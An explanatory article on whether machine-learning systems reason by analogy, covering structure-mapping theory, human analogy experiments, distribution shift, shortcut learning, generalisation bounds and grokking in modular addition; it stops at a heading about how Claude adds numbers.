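# Whether Machine-Learning Systems Can Reason by Analogy from a Known Case to a New One

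## What it means to carry a known case over to a new one

Analogical reasoning means using a known case to draw a conclusion about a new one, based on relations the two cases share. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades. It is now also a question about machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. People disagree about how much training helps such a system with a case unlike any of those examples.

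A child who knows that two plus two is four can say without counting that there are four bananas on a table after someone puts down two and then two more. The sum is the source case, the known one from which the child reasons, and the fruit is the target case, the new one to which the child reasons. The child matches the first 2 with the first pair of bananas, the second 2 with the second pair, and adding with putting the pairs together. The objects change from numbers to fruit, but the relation "is the sum of" stays the same. The 4 does not yet have a match in the target case, so the child infers one, a total of four bananas. The colour and ripeness of the fruit don't matter, and the same reasoning would work for chairs.

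Two litres of water mixed with two litres of pure alcohol make about 3.9 litres, because the two kinds of molecule pack together more tightly than either does alone. The parts match up just as they did for the bananas, but the volumes don't add up to four litres. The sum does work for mass, so two kilograms of each liquid make four kilograms, because mixing neither adds nor removes matter. Masses add up for any two liquids, while volumes do so only for some. A person who reasons well by analogy therefore needs to know both the sum and whether the quantity in the target case is one that adds up.

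### Relations and the things that stand in them

The psychologist Dedre Gentner set out a theory of how the matching works in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Gentner describes a situation in terms of objects, such as the sun and a planet, and their attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to one object, as in "the sun is yellow", while a relation needs at least two, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". Someone drawing an analogy pairs the objects of the source case with objects of the target case, drops the attributes and tries to keep the relations. If R(a, b) is true in the source case, and a is paired with c and b with d, then R(c, d) is the conclusion to try in the target case.

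On this view, the number of shared features is a poor guide to how good an analogy is. The proportion 3:6::2:4 works because 6 is twice 3 and 4 is twice 2. The number 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, but that doesn't make the proportion any better than 3:6::200:400. Similarly, a battery is like a reservoir in that both store energy and release it to power something else. Gentner remarks that both may also tend to be cylindrical, but this doesn't improve the analogy.

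Strictly, Gentner would class the child's step from "2 + 2 = 4" to bananas as the application of an abstraction rather than an analogy, since numbers have no colour or shape to leave behind. A child who had only ever added pebbles, and then added bananas, would have some attributes to drop. Gentner treats the difference as a matter of degree. The more abstract the objects in the source case, the more the comparison looks like the use of a general law. The two belong together when asking what a machine can do, because both require carrying a relation over to new objects.

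Keeping relations and dropping attributes still leaves too much to carry. Take the old comparison of the atom to the solar system, with the nucleus as the sun and the electron as a planet. The sun is more massive than the planet. It is also hotter than the planet. Both facts are relations between the same two objects, but only the first has a place in the analogy. Gentner accounts for this by what she calls the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, in which higher-order relations such as "causes" tie the individual ones together. For the sun and a planet, Newton's law of gravitation supplies the ties:

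F = G · m(sun) · m(planet) / R²

Here F is the force between the two bodies, G a constant and R the distance. Force is also mass times acceleration, so the same F equals m(planet) · a(planet) and m(sun) · a(sun). The lighter body must therefore accelerate more, which is why the planet goes round the sun and not the reverse. In the atom an electrical force takes the place of gravity, and the charges of the nucleus and the electron replace the masses in the first equation:

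F = k · q(nucleus) · q(electron) / R²

The constant is different, but the pattern of dependence is the same, including the lighter electron's greater acceleration. Temperature doesn't appear in either set of equations, so "hotter than" is not carried over. In Gentner's view, a person can choose which relations to carry over without knowing the equations. A rough sense that mass, force and motion are connected is often enough.

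The systematicity principle also favours causal knowledge, without any special rule for causes. Suppose a teacher explains how a house cools in winter by comparing heat to water in a vessel. A pupil could carry over the fact that the vessel has a lid, as the house has a roof. But the pupil will get more from the fact that a puncture in the vessel causes the water to flow out. The principle favours this second fact because "causes" links several relations into one chain.

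Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, written four decades after the original theory, reports general agreement that people match cases in roughly this way. Gentner proposed that theory and so is not a neutral judge of its acceptance, and there have been rival accounts. Keith Holyoak defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal and proposed that the goal steers the matching. But the accounts agree on much, including that each object in one case gets a single partner in the other, and that when two relations match, the objects that fill corresponding places in them must match as well. If the sun is matched to the nucleus in "attracts", it cannot be matched to the electron in "revolves around". They also agree on how inferences arise. When the source case contains a relation that is connected to the matched ones but has no counterpart yet in the target case, the reasoner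 projects it onto the target as a candidate inference, as with the four bananas.

Gentner stresses that analogy does not guarantee truth, so a reasoner has to check each candidate inference. It must fit the matched structure, it must not contradict what the reasoner already knows about the target case, and it should bear on the reasoner's goal if there is one. The inference that the jug holds four litres passes the check on structure. Only someone who knows how water and alcohol mix, or who looks at the jug, will reject it. Matching cannot supply this knowledge, because the mapping rules in the 1983 theory depend only on the form of a description, such as how many objects a predicate takes, and not on its content.

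The theory also assumes a description that already separates objects, attributes and relations as a person would. A system that learns from raw text or images gets no such description. It would have to arrive at something equivalent to "pair", "put together" and "sum" before it could match anything.

### Knowing a useful case and failing to think of it

Structure-mapping concerns what happens once a reasoner has both cases in mind, but in ordinary life the reasoner must first think of the source case. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested how readily university students think of one, using a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. One good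 answer is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. People rarely find this answer; only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects did, both with prompting.

Before seeing the puzzle, some of the students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from all sides, but the dictator inside has mined them so that only a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the general to the doctor. The fit is imperfect, because the mines threaten the army in the story, whereas the rays themselves do the damage in the puzzle. The puzzle also doesn't mention several routes into the body. And people don't naturally think of a ray as divisible; Duncker had more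 success when he wrote "particles" instead.

In the first of five experiments, forty students worked on the puzzle aloud, and the experimenter told those who had read a story to use it as a hint. All ten who had read the fortress story found the converging rays, three of them only after the experimenter sent them back to it. None of the ten without a story did. The second experiment replaced the experimenter with a printed booklet, in case the conversation had been leading people to the answer. It also added a story with the same solution but a quite different problem, in which the general splits his troops to stage a parade that the whole country can see at once. This partial match to the puzzle helped, but less than the fortress story, which matched it more fully.

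All of these students knew that the story might help, but some students in the fourth experiment did not. They all memorised three stories for what they thought was a recall test, took a short break and then received the tumour puzzle. For one group, the instructions added that one of the stories might offer a hint. In that group 11 of 12 students solved the puzzle, compared with 3 of 15 in the other. Gick and Holyoak thought it likely that only one of those three had noticed the analogy. A difference in memory cannot explain the gap, because the two groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling on average about 32 and 34 of its 43 component statements. Judging by the group that received the hint, the students without it could have applied the story. The fifth experiment removed the two distracting stories. More students then solved the puzzle unaided, but a third of all those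 who had read the story still needed the hint.

| Source case and instructions | Students | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| Fortress story, hint, experimenter present | 10 | 100% |
| No story, experimenter present | 10 | 0% |
| Fortress story, hint, booklet | 47 | 76% |
| Parade story, hint, booklet | 45 | 49% |
| No story, booklet | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story among three in memory, hint | 12 | 92% |
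| Fortress story among three in memory, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story alone in memory, before the hint | 37 | 43% |
| The same students, after the hint | 37 | 76% |

The third experiment does not fit the table because the students read only the general's problem and had to solve it themselves. Of 45 students, 22 thought of splitting the army. Even with an explicit suggestion to use their earlier answers, only 9 of those 22 then split the rays, compared with 3 of the other 23.

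The groups were small, and Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from one puzzle and a handful of stories. But Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison at Purdue University and again found that students with a hint did significantly better. A more serious objection is that people don't usually acquire knowledge by memorising stories in a laboratory. When researchers asked people to build a persuasive argument, they came up with analogies much more freely, though they may have invented them rather than remembered them. Gentner describes a later study that addressed both problems by using popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that the participants had already seen. When a new scenario resembled a film on the surface, 70% retrieved the film and used it in their argument, compared with 30% when the scenario shared the film's relations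 but little of its surface. Gentner concludes that people seldom transfer a solution spontaneously unless the two cases also look alike. Experts do better at this within their own field.

More than one source case can help. In Gick and Holyoak's *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), a summary of a single story, a statement of its principle and a diagram each made little difference to transfer. Other participants read two stories with the same underlying solution. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), who extended that work, report that transfer rose with the quality of the schema that people drew from the pair. A schema here is the pattern the stories share, without their particulars, roughly "when one large force would do harm, send many small ones from different sides".

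An analogy can also lead people astray. In a third story in the first experiment, the general dug a tunnel under the mines. This story matches the tumour puzzle as well as the fortress story does until the solution, which suggests surgery, and the puzzle rules surgery out. Eight of the ten students who read it nevertheless proposed some kind of operation, against 43% of the others. Even a sound analogy reduced the number of other solutions students suggested. In the booklet experiment, students with the fortress story suggested an average of 1.17 solutions besides the converging rays, against 2.12 for students without a story. Only 2% of those with the story suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, against 28% of those without one.

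### Training examples, test examples and unfamiliar cases

A neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models and image recognisers, is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train one, engineers feed in an example, compare the output with the right answer, and have a program adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over many examples. Everything the network learns to do comes from these adjustments, without anyone entering a rule for addition or for recognising a cat.

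To find out whether a network has done more than store the answers, engineers hold back some examples from training and test it on those. The held-back examples normally come from the same pool as the others. Statisticians call this pool a distribution, meaning a range of possible cases together with how often each turns up. If there are enough held-back examples, the average error on them is a good estimate of the average error over the whole training distribution, P. The network's error may be larger on cases from some other distribution, Q, and the test can't show by how much.

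Mathematical guarantees of generalisation mostly cover new data from the same distribution as the training data. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main theories. One of them, the "probably approximately correct" framework, concerns whether a model that has learned from a random sample can be expected to make few errors on new data from that distribution. According to the review, the mathematics is less well established for adapting a model to somewhat different data or applying it to a new domain by analogy.

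A case is out-of-distribution if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it. Suppose a network is trained only on written sums about apples and chairs, with no number above 99. "37 chairs and 12 chairs" is an ordinary case for it, even if that sum never appeared in training. "Two bananas and two bananas" is out-of-distribution because of the objects, though bananas would seem no harder than apples to a person. A sum with numbers in the millions is out-of-distribution because of the quantities. Whether a case is out-of-distribution depends on the system's training, so the same question can be ordinary for one network and out-of-distribution for another. It is also a matter of degree, since the training examples might have included bananas once in a million sums.

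When the cases in use differ from the cases in training, engineers speak of distribution shift. Muffy Calder, head of the College of Science and Engineering at the University of Glasgow, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that a component's behaviour depends on how its training data relates to its test data, and on how that relates to the data it will receive in real life (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The second comparison is much harder to make because nobody has the real-life data in advance.

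A network may be able to handle an out-of-distribution case. If a network trained on sums about apples and chairs has learned something that works as "is the sum of" for any objects, it should also be able to add bananas. If it has learned many facts about apples and chairs instead, it may well fail on bananas. In either case, it could score excellently on further sums about apples and chairs.

### Capacity, initiative and reliability

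People debating whether machines reason by analogy often mix up three questions: whether a system can apply a relation to new objects at all, whether it does so unprompted, and whether it does so reliably. Evidence that settles one question may have little bearing on the others.

Garrett Kenyon, a physicist and neuroscientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote in *AI's Big Challenge*, a Scientific American opinion piece from around 2019, that deep neural networks showed "no capacity to learn by analogy". His main evidence was an experiment at Brown University in which networks memorised templates of the training images and failed to learn the concept of sameness. Those particular networks failed on a particular task, but no number of such failures could show that every network must fail. A single success would refute the claim, provided the objects were truly new to the system and it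 could get the answer only through the relation between them.

Finding out whether a system makes the connection unprompted requires a different test. The Michigan students plainly had the capacity, since 92% of them used the fortress story when given a hint, but most of those without a hint did not use it. A tester who puts the source case directly above the target case and asks for the match has already made the connection for the system. The result may therefore be a poor guide to how the system will behave in use, where often nobody knows which earlier case is relevant. Testers can as easily make the reverse mistake of assuming that a system that misses an analogy cannot complete it, when one sentence of help may be enough. Ilievski and colleagues write that humans excel at handling out-of-distribution cases while data-driven systems struggle, and the students' 20% without a hint shows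 how much can depend on one, so a fair comparison gives people and systems the same hint.

Reliability is a rate, so measuring it takes many cases, including some in which the relation does not carry over. A system that answered "four" to every question about two of something and two of something else would be right about bananas, chairs and kilograms but wrong about the jug, and it would get a perfect score on a test that left the jug out. How high the rate needs to be depends on how much harm an error would do, and the harm would be greatest where people propose to use such systems in war. *AI would have failed to protect Mosul*, published by CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, says that AI can help in familiar combat situations but struggles with new ones. This is best read as a claim about reliability, so a clever answer to one new puzzle would not refute it.

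## Why fitting the examples does not settle which rule is learned

Training pushes a network towards right answers on its examples, by whatever rule happens to produce them. Write the examples as pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as a written sum, and each y is its right answer. Let h be the rule that the network computes with its current weights, and let the loss ℓ be a number that grows as the answer h(x) gets further from y. Training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

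average loss = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe empirical risk minimisation as the standard training procedure. It chooses the model h with the lowest average loss on the training examples, with the aim of achieving a low average loss over the whole training distribution P. What h does with inputs that P never produces affects neither average.

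Suppose that P contains only sums about apples, with numbers from 0 to 9, and that the training examples include all 100 of them. One network might learn the equivalent of a table, in which the row for "two apples and two apples" holds a 4. Another might learn to start at the first number, count up by the second and ignore the noun. Both networks have an average loss of zero, and testing them on more questions from P can't distinguish them.

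For two bananas plus two bananas, the procedure gives 4. The table has no row for that sum, so a network that works like a table will produce some number that its training never checked. Each of the 100 banana sums could get any answer from 0 to 18, so there are 19¹⁰⁰ possible rules, a number with 128 digits, that give the same answers for apples. Only one of them is right about every banana sum. Testing the network on apple sums held back from training would expose the bare table, but not a rule that counts up for apples and answers 0 for everything else.

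The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1946 for reasoning in general. In a version with an updated date, a thing is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every green emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Goodman rejected the natural reply that "green" is simpler. He argued that people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030 and green from then on) would find "green" more complicated, because they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

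*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a version of this problem for image recognition. In every training photograph of a cat or a dog, the top-left pixel is red. The network may learn to tell cats from dogs, or it may learn a rule that labels them correctly when the pixel is red and swaps the labels when it is yellow. Both rules fit the photographs perfectly, and a network can represent one nearly as easily as the other. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, so something besides the examples must make it less likely to be learned.

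An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to settle on some rules rather than others when the examples allow many. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem implies that a method can be good at learning only the kinds of function its bias favours. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) summarise the theorem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* as showing that if any function could have produced the data, no method does better than another on average.

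### One hundred runs of the same training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much the rule a model learns can depend on chance. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

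All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs like those in training. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A network at the bottom of that range treats any sentence made of the same words as if it followed, ignoring the relation of who visited whom. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides the 100 networks into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that handles a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

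BERT is a small model by today's standards, but the spread of its scores matters more here than their level. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many rules that score equally well on held-back data. They varied arbitrary details, such as the number that seeds a network's random choices, in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. In every field, networks with matching scores behaved differently on tests of conditions outside training, so an engineer can't tell from the ordinary test scores which network will work best in those conditions.

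### Birds, tanks and ink marks

Sometimes the training data favour the wrong rule because they contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. Sagawa and colleagues created one by pasting pictures of birds onto new backgrounds, then trained a network to sort waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same photographs, reports that 95% of each kind of bird in the training set had the matching background, water or land. Of 4,795 training photographs, only 56 showed a waterbird on land.

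A rule that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time on this distribution but always wrong about a bird on the unexpected background. The trained network did better but had the same weakness. It classified every training photograph correctly and scored 97.3% on new photographs with the same mix, but it scored only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

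The network had therefore fitted the exceptions in its training set without learning much that helped with new ones. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for a network to memorise individual photographs. With this penalty, a network given ordinary training correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training photographs and 21.3% of its new ones. The first network seems to have combined a rule about backgrounds with something like a table of exceptions.

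To fix this, the researchers minimised the average loss of whichever group currently had the highest average loss, instead of the average loss over all photographs. This worked well only when they also used the penalty or stopped training early.

| Training method | New photographs, average | New photographs, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
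| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

This works only if someone labels the background of every training photograph, which requires knowing about the shortcut in advance. The repair can also weaken when the makeup of the rare group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within that group, and most existing remedies became notably less accurate on it.

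In a common version of the best-known story about a shortcut, the US Army trained a network to find camouflaged tanks, using photographs of woods with and without them. The network perfectly sorted the photographs held back from training but failed on a fresh set. Someone noticed that the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

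There is no good evidence that the tank story is true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the writer Gwern, collects many versions and traces none of them to a primary source. The earliest in print dates from 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, told it as a "legend" in which the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. In other versions, the photos differ in the time of day or in how a laboratory developed the film, and the tanks may be American, Soviet or plywood.

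The story may have started with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on recognising tanks and suggested from the audience that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had shown this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. They reported no such failure in their 1964 paper, and Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The project's preliminary studies also considered a processing step that removes overall brightness. Gwern thinks Fredkin was probably at a talk about this system and that people turned his suggestion into a finding as they retold it, which is plausible but unproven.

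D'Amour and colleagues cite a better example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Unlike in the 100 BERT runs, the most accurate rule for the training distribution had to use the ink, because it carried information, possibly including things the doctor knew and the photograph didn't show. Retraining with another random seed would therefore not help. The ink would be missing in use, when the network is supposed to contribute to the diagnosis.

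### What a good score can guarantee

Mathematicians have worked out how much a low error on the training distribution P can guarantee about a different distribution Q. The standard result is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers yes-or-no questions. For any rule h in the class of rules that the learner can choose from,

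error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ · d(P, Q) + λ

Training reduces the error on P, and an ordinary test estimates it. Half the distance d(P, Q) is the largest gap between how often two rules disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q, across all pairs of rules in the class. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of the errors on P and Q that any single rule in the class can achieve. If half the distance is 4 percentage points and λ is 2, a rule with a 1% error on P has an error of at most 7% on Q.

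The proof compares the rule h with the best joint rule, h*. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on Q more often than on P by at most half the distance, and on P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and half the distance gives the bound.

If λ is large, no single rule does well on both distributions, and training on P alone can't be expected to produce a rule that does well on Q. Suppose the question is always whether mixing two litres of liquid with two more makes four litres, and the liquids are never named. If P contains only water mixed with water and Q only water mixed with alcohol, the correct answer is always yes on P and no on Q. Every rule must then be wrong about one of them, so λ is 1. The distance is zero because the questions are identical.

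In the fruit example, the distance can make the bound uninformative. Suppose the question is whether two piles together hold ten or more pieces of fruit, with P made up of apples and Q of bananas. Counting gives the right answer for both, so λ is zero. But the class may also contain a rule that counts for apples and gives the opposite answer for anything else. The two rules never disagree on P and always disagree on Q, so half the distance is 1, and the bound allows an error of up to 100%. No rule can exceed that, so the bound gives no information about bananas. This doesn't mean a network will fail, since one that had learned to count would get every banana question right. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a single irrelevant pixel that changes between training and use is enough to make the distance as large as it can be.

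The terms are also hard to measure. Ben-David and colleagues show that engineers can estimate the distance without knowing any right answers on Q, by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, though finding the best such classifier usually takes too much computation. *ODD* (2025) reports that this difficulty usually prevents people from using such bounds to estimate accuracy on new data directly. Engineers can also shrink the distance by training the network so that its internal features no longer reveal which distribution an input came from. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that making inputs look alike cannot supply right answers that the original data held no information about.

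Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee that does cover the stray pixel. Suppose the true rule depends on at most k of the n features of an input, and the learner considers only rules that use at most k. If the learner sees roughly (v + k log n)/ε examples, where v measures how flexible the rules are, then every rule that fits them all has an error of at most ε. This holds on Q as well as P, provided the two distributions match on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use, even if they differ in every other way.

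In the fruit example the features are the noun and the two numbers, and counting needs only the numbers. A learner restricted to two features can't pick the rule that reverses itself for bananas, because that rule needs all three. The guarantee covers bananas if the same numbers turn up as often as in the examples, but it doesn't cover piles of a million apples, because the numbers are different. It also assumes that someone has divided the input into meaningful features, although Aaronson and colleagues extend it to cases where the relevant information is spread across many features.

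### What tips training towards the general rule

Real networks are not restricted in this way, but several things can make them more likely to learn the general rule. The most direct is varied data, because it eliminates rules that fit only a narrower set of examples. If the sums also mention chairs, coins and oranges, a rule that answers 0 for everything except apples no longer fits. Engineers can also create some variety themselves. Randomly brightening and darkening training photographs, as is now common, would stop overall brightness from predicting whether a photograph contains a tank.

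Theorists have begun to work out how much variety is enough. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) bounds the error on unseen kinds of data using a measure of how complex the task is across kinds, assuming that some rule does reasonably well on every kind. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives bounds that tighten as both the number of kinds and the number of examples of each kind grow.

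Varied data can still be repetitive in some respects. Language models train on text about almost everything, yet Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that they come to associate particular sentence patterns with particular subjects, sometimes strongly enough to override what a sentence means. The effect appeared in OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion weights and in the much larger GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick. Shaib recommends varying the sentence patterns within each subject, which requires someone to have noticed the problem first.

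Neural networks also have a bias towards simple rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain its effects by comparing learning to compressing a file. The best rule is the one that minimises

length of the rule + length of the data once the rule is known

For three sums about apples, a table of three rows may well be shorter than instructions for counting. For 100 sums about each of fifty objects, the table needs 5,000 rows, while the instructions stay the same length. In the bird photographs, the background gives a very short rule, but each of the roughly 240 exceptions needs a correction. With more photographs in the same proportions, the corrections increase until the background rule and its corrections together are longer than a rule about the birds themselves. Marty and colleagues found that networks' choice of features followed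 this pattern on a partly artificial benchmark. They also found that more data sometimes did harm, because it made a complicated but unreliable cue from the surroundings worth learning.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that a preference for simplicity helps only when the truth is simple. For the jug of water and alcohol, plain addition is the simpler rule, but it is wrong. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that different image tasks benefit from different strengths of this preference. An early preference for a shortcut also does not always last. According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the many examples that fit it produce hardly any error to correct. The few exceptions then have more influence on the weights, and in sufficiently capable models this can be enough to overcome the shortcut.

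Engineers can also build a symmetry into the network's architecture, meaning a change to the input that should leave the answer unchanged or change it in a matching way. For example, moving a dog to another corner of a photograph should not change the answer "dog". Mitchell and Bowers (2021) tried this in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, using a task devised by the psychologist Gary Marcus in 1998. The network has to copy five-digit binary numbers. All 16 training examples are even, so the last digit is always 0, and all 16 test examples are odd. People have no trouble with the odd numbers, but an ordinary network averaged 12% correct on them over 100 training runs. A digit of 0 adds nothing to the network's calculation, so training never adjusted the weights attached to the last position.

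The other network used the same weights at every position, a design called convolution that is common in image recognition. With this design, shifting the input digits shifts the output by the same amount, or f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), where f is the network's calculation and T is the shift. What the network learned about copying a digit in one position therefore applied in every other, and it scored 100%. Both defenders and critics of neural networks had often assumed that such transfer requires the training and test examples to share some feature.

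But the symmetry has to suit the task. Mitchell and Bowers also had networks distinguish the pattern in "wo fe wo" from the one in "wo fe fe", using words absent from training. Shifting positions is the wrong symmetry for that task, so they had to work out another. The useful symmetry for apples and bananas would be swapping one noun for another, but a network with that symmetry built in could never learn that water and alcohol behave differently from water and water.

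Scale alone may not remove the need for such design. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 109 million weights to predict planets' positions from 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R², a measure of fit that reaches 1 for a perfect match, above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet. A network that had learned something like Newton's law of gravitation should have learned this task easily, and a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover the law. The transformer's answers implied a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and did not depend on distance.

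Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with forces. A network trained only on positions could therefore learn either method, and 20 billion tokens of data, the small units in which the network read the positions, did not settle which. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that modest changes in design did. The original network, a transformer, received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. In simplified tests, more data improved the network's map of space, with diminishing returns, while giving each symbol a longer internal description soon stopped helping. Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols with ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these changes, the transformer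 learned to fit ellipses.

The model came to represent forces only when the researchers also restricted it to the most recent positions. Under Newton's laws, if the time steps are short enough, the next position depends only on the current one and the one before. This restriction is a mild hint compared with building in the law itself, but the researchers could choose it because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for.

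## Experiments with arithmetic and invented rules

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, observed a real network start with something like the table of apple sums and end with a general method. They trained it on modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 on reaching a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. They used 113 instead of 12, so 60 + 70 gives 17, which is 130 minus 113.

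The network, a small transformer, received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 3 follows 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

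### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the trained weights what the network was computing. Its method can be pictured as turning a pointer on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. The network represents the number a as the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. If k is 1, each number sits one mark beyond the previous one, and if k is 14, it sits 14 marks beyond. To add b, the network turns the pointer further by the angle w·b. Because the dial is a circle, adding 113 brings the pointer back to where it was, as modular addition requires.

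The network holds each angle as a sine and a cosine, and it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c, from 0 to 112, a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, but on a single dial a wrong answer can score almost as high. With k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.998. This network used five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If the dials count equally, the right answer scores 5, while an answer off by one scores about −2 because it is far from the right mark on four of the five dials.

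To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five dials' contributions greatly increased the loss. Deleting everything except those contributions reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

The same technique showed when the network had developed this method. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between then and about pass 9,400, deleting the five dials increasingly damaged its answers to the training sums, even though its scores on both training and test sums hardly changed. The network was coming to rely on rotation even for sums it had already memorised. The test score jumped only in the next 4,600 passes, as the network lost the memorised answers.

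The network switched from memorising to rotation because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Rotation gets the sums right with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar restraint, the network never switched. When the researchers trained it on a larger share of the sums, the delay disappeared and both scores improved together. Both results fit Marty and colleagues' comparison of learning to compressing a file.

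He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network that added modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons, the small units that make up the network, settled on a single value of k. One neuron gives a noisy answer, but most of the noise cancels when the network adds all the neurons' outputs. In the researchers' idealised formula for 2 + 5, the remaining noise boosts 4 (double 2) and 10 (double 5) half as much as 7 is boosted, so 7 still scores highest. The k a neuron ends up with depends on chance, because the values compete during training and one that starts out strong and well aligned grows fastest.

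It is less clear why training produces the circular pattern. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find a method just because a network can represent it, and that earlier analyses assumed the circular pattern from the outset. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same sums.

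*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three mid-sized language models, trained on general text, arrange numbers along a kind of spiral and add them by rotation, much as networks trained only on sums do.

For the banana question, though, the small network's success has a strict limit. All 113 numbers appeared in its training, so the test sums were new pairs of familiar numbers. Handling new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. The network could not add a 114th symbol to anything, because that symbol would have no learned place on any dial.

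### How Claude adds 36 and 59

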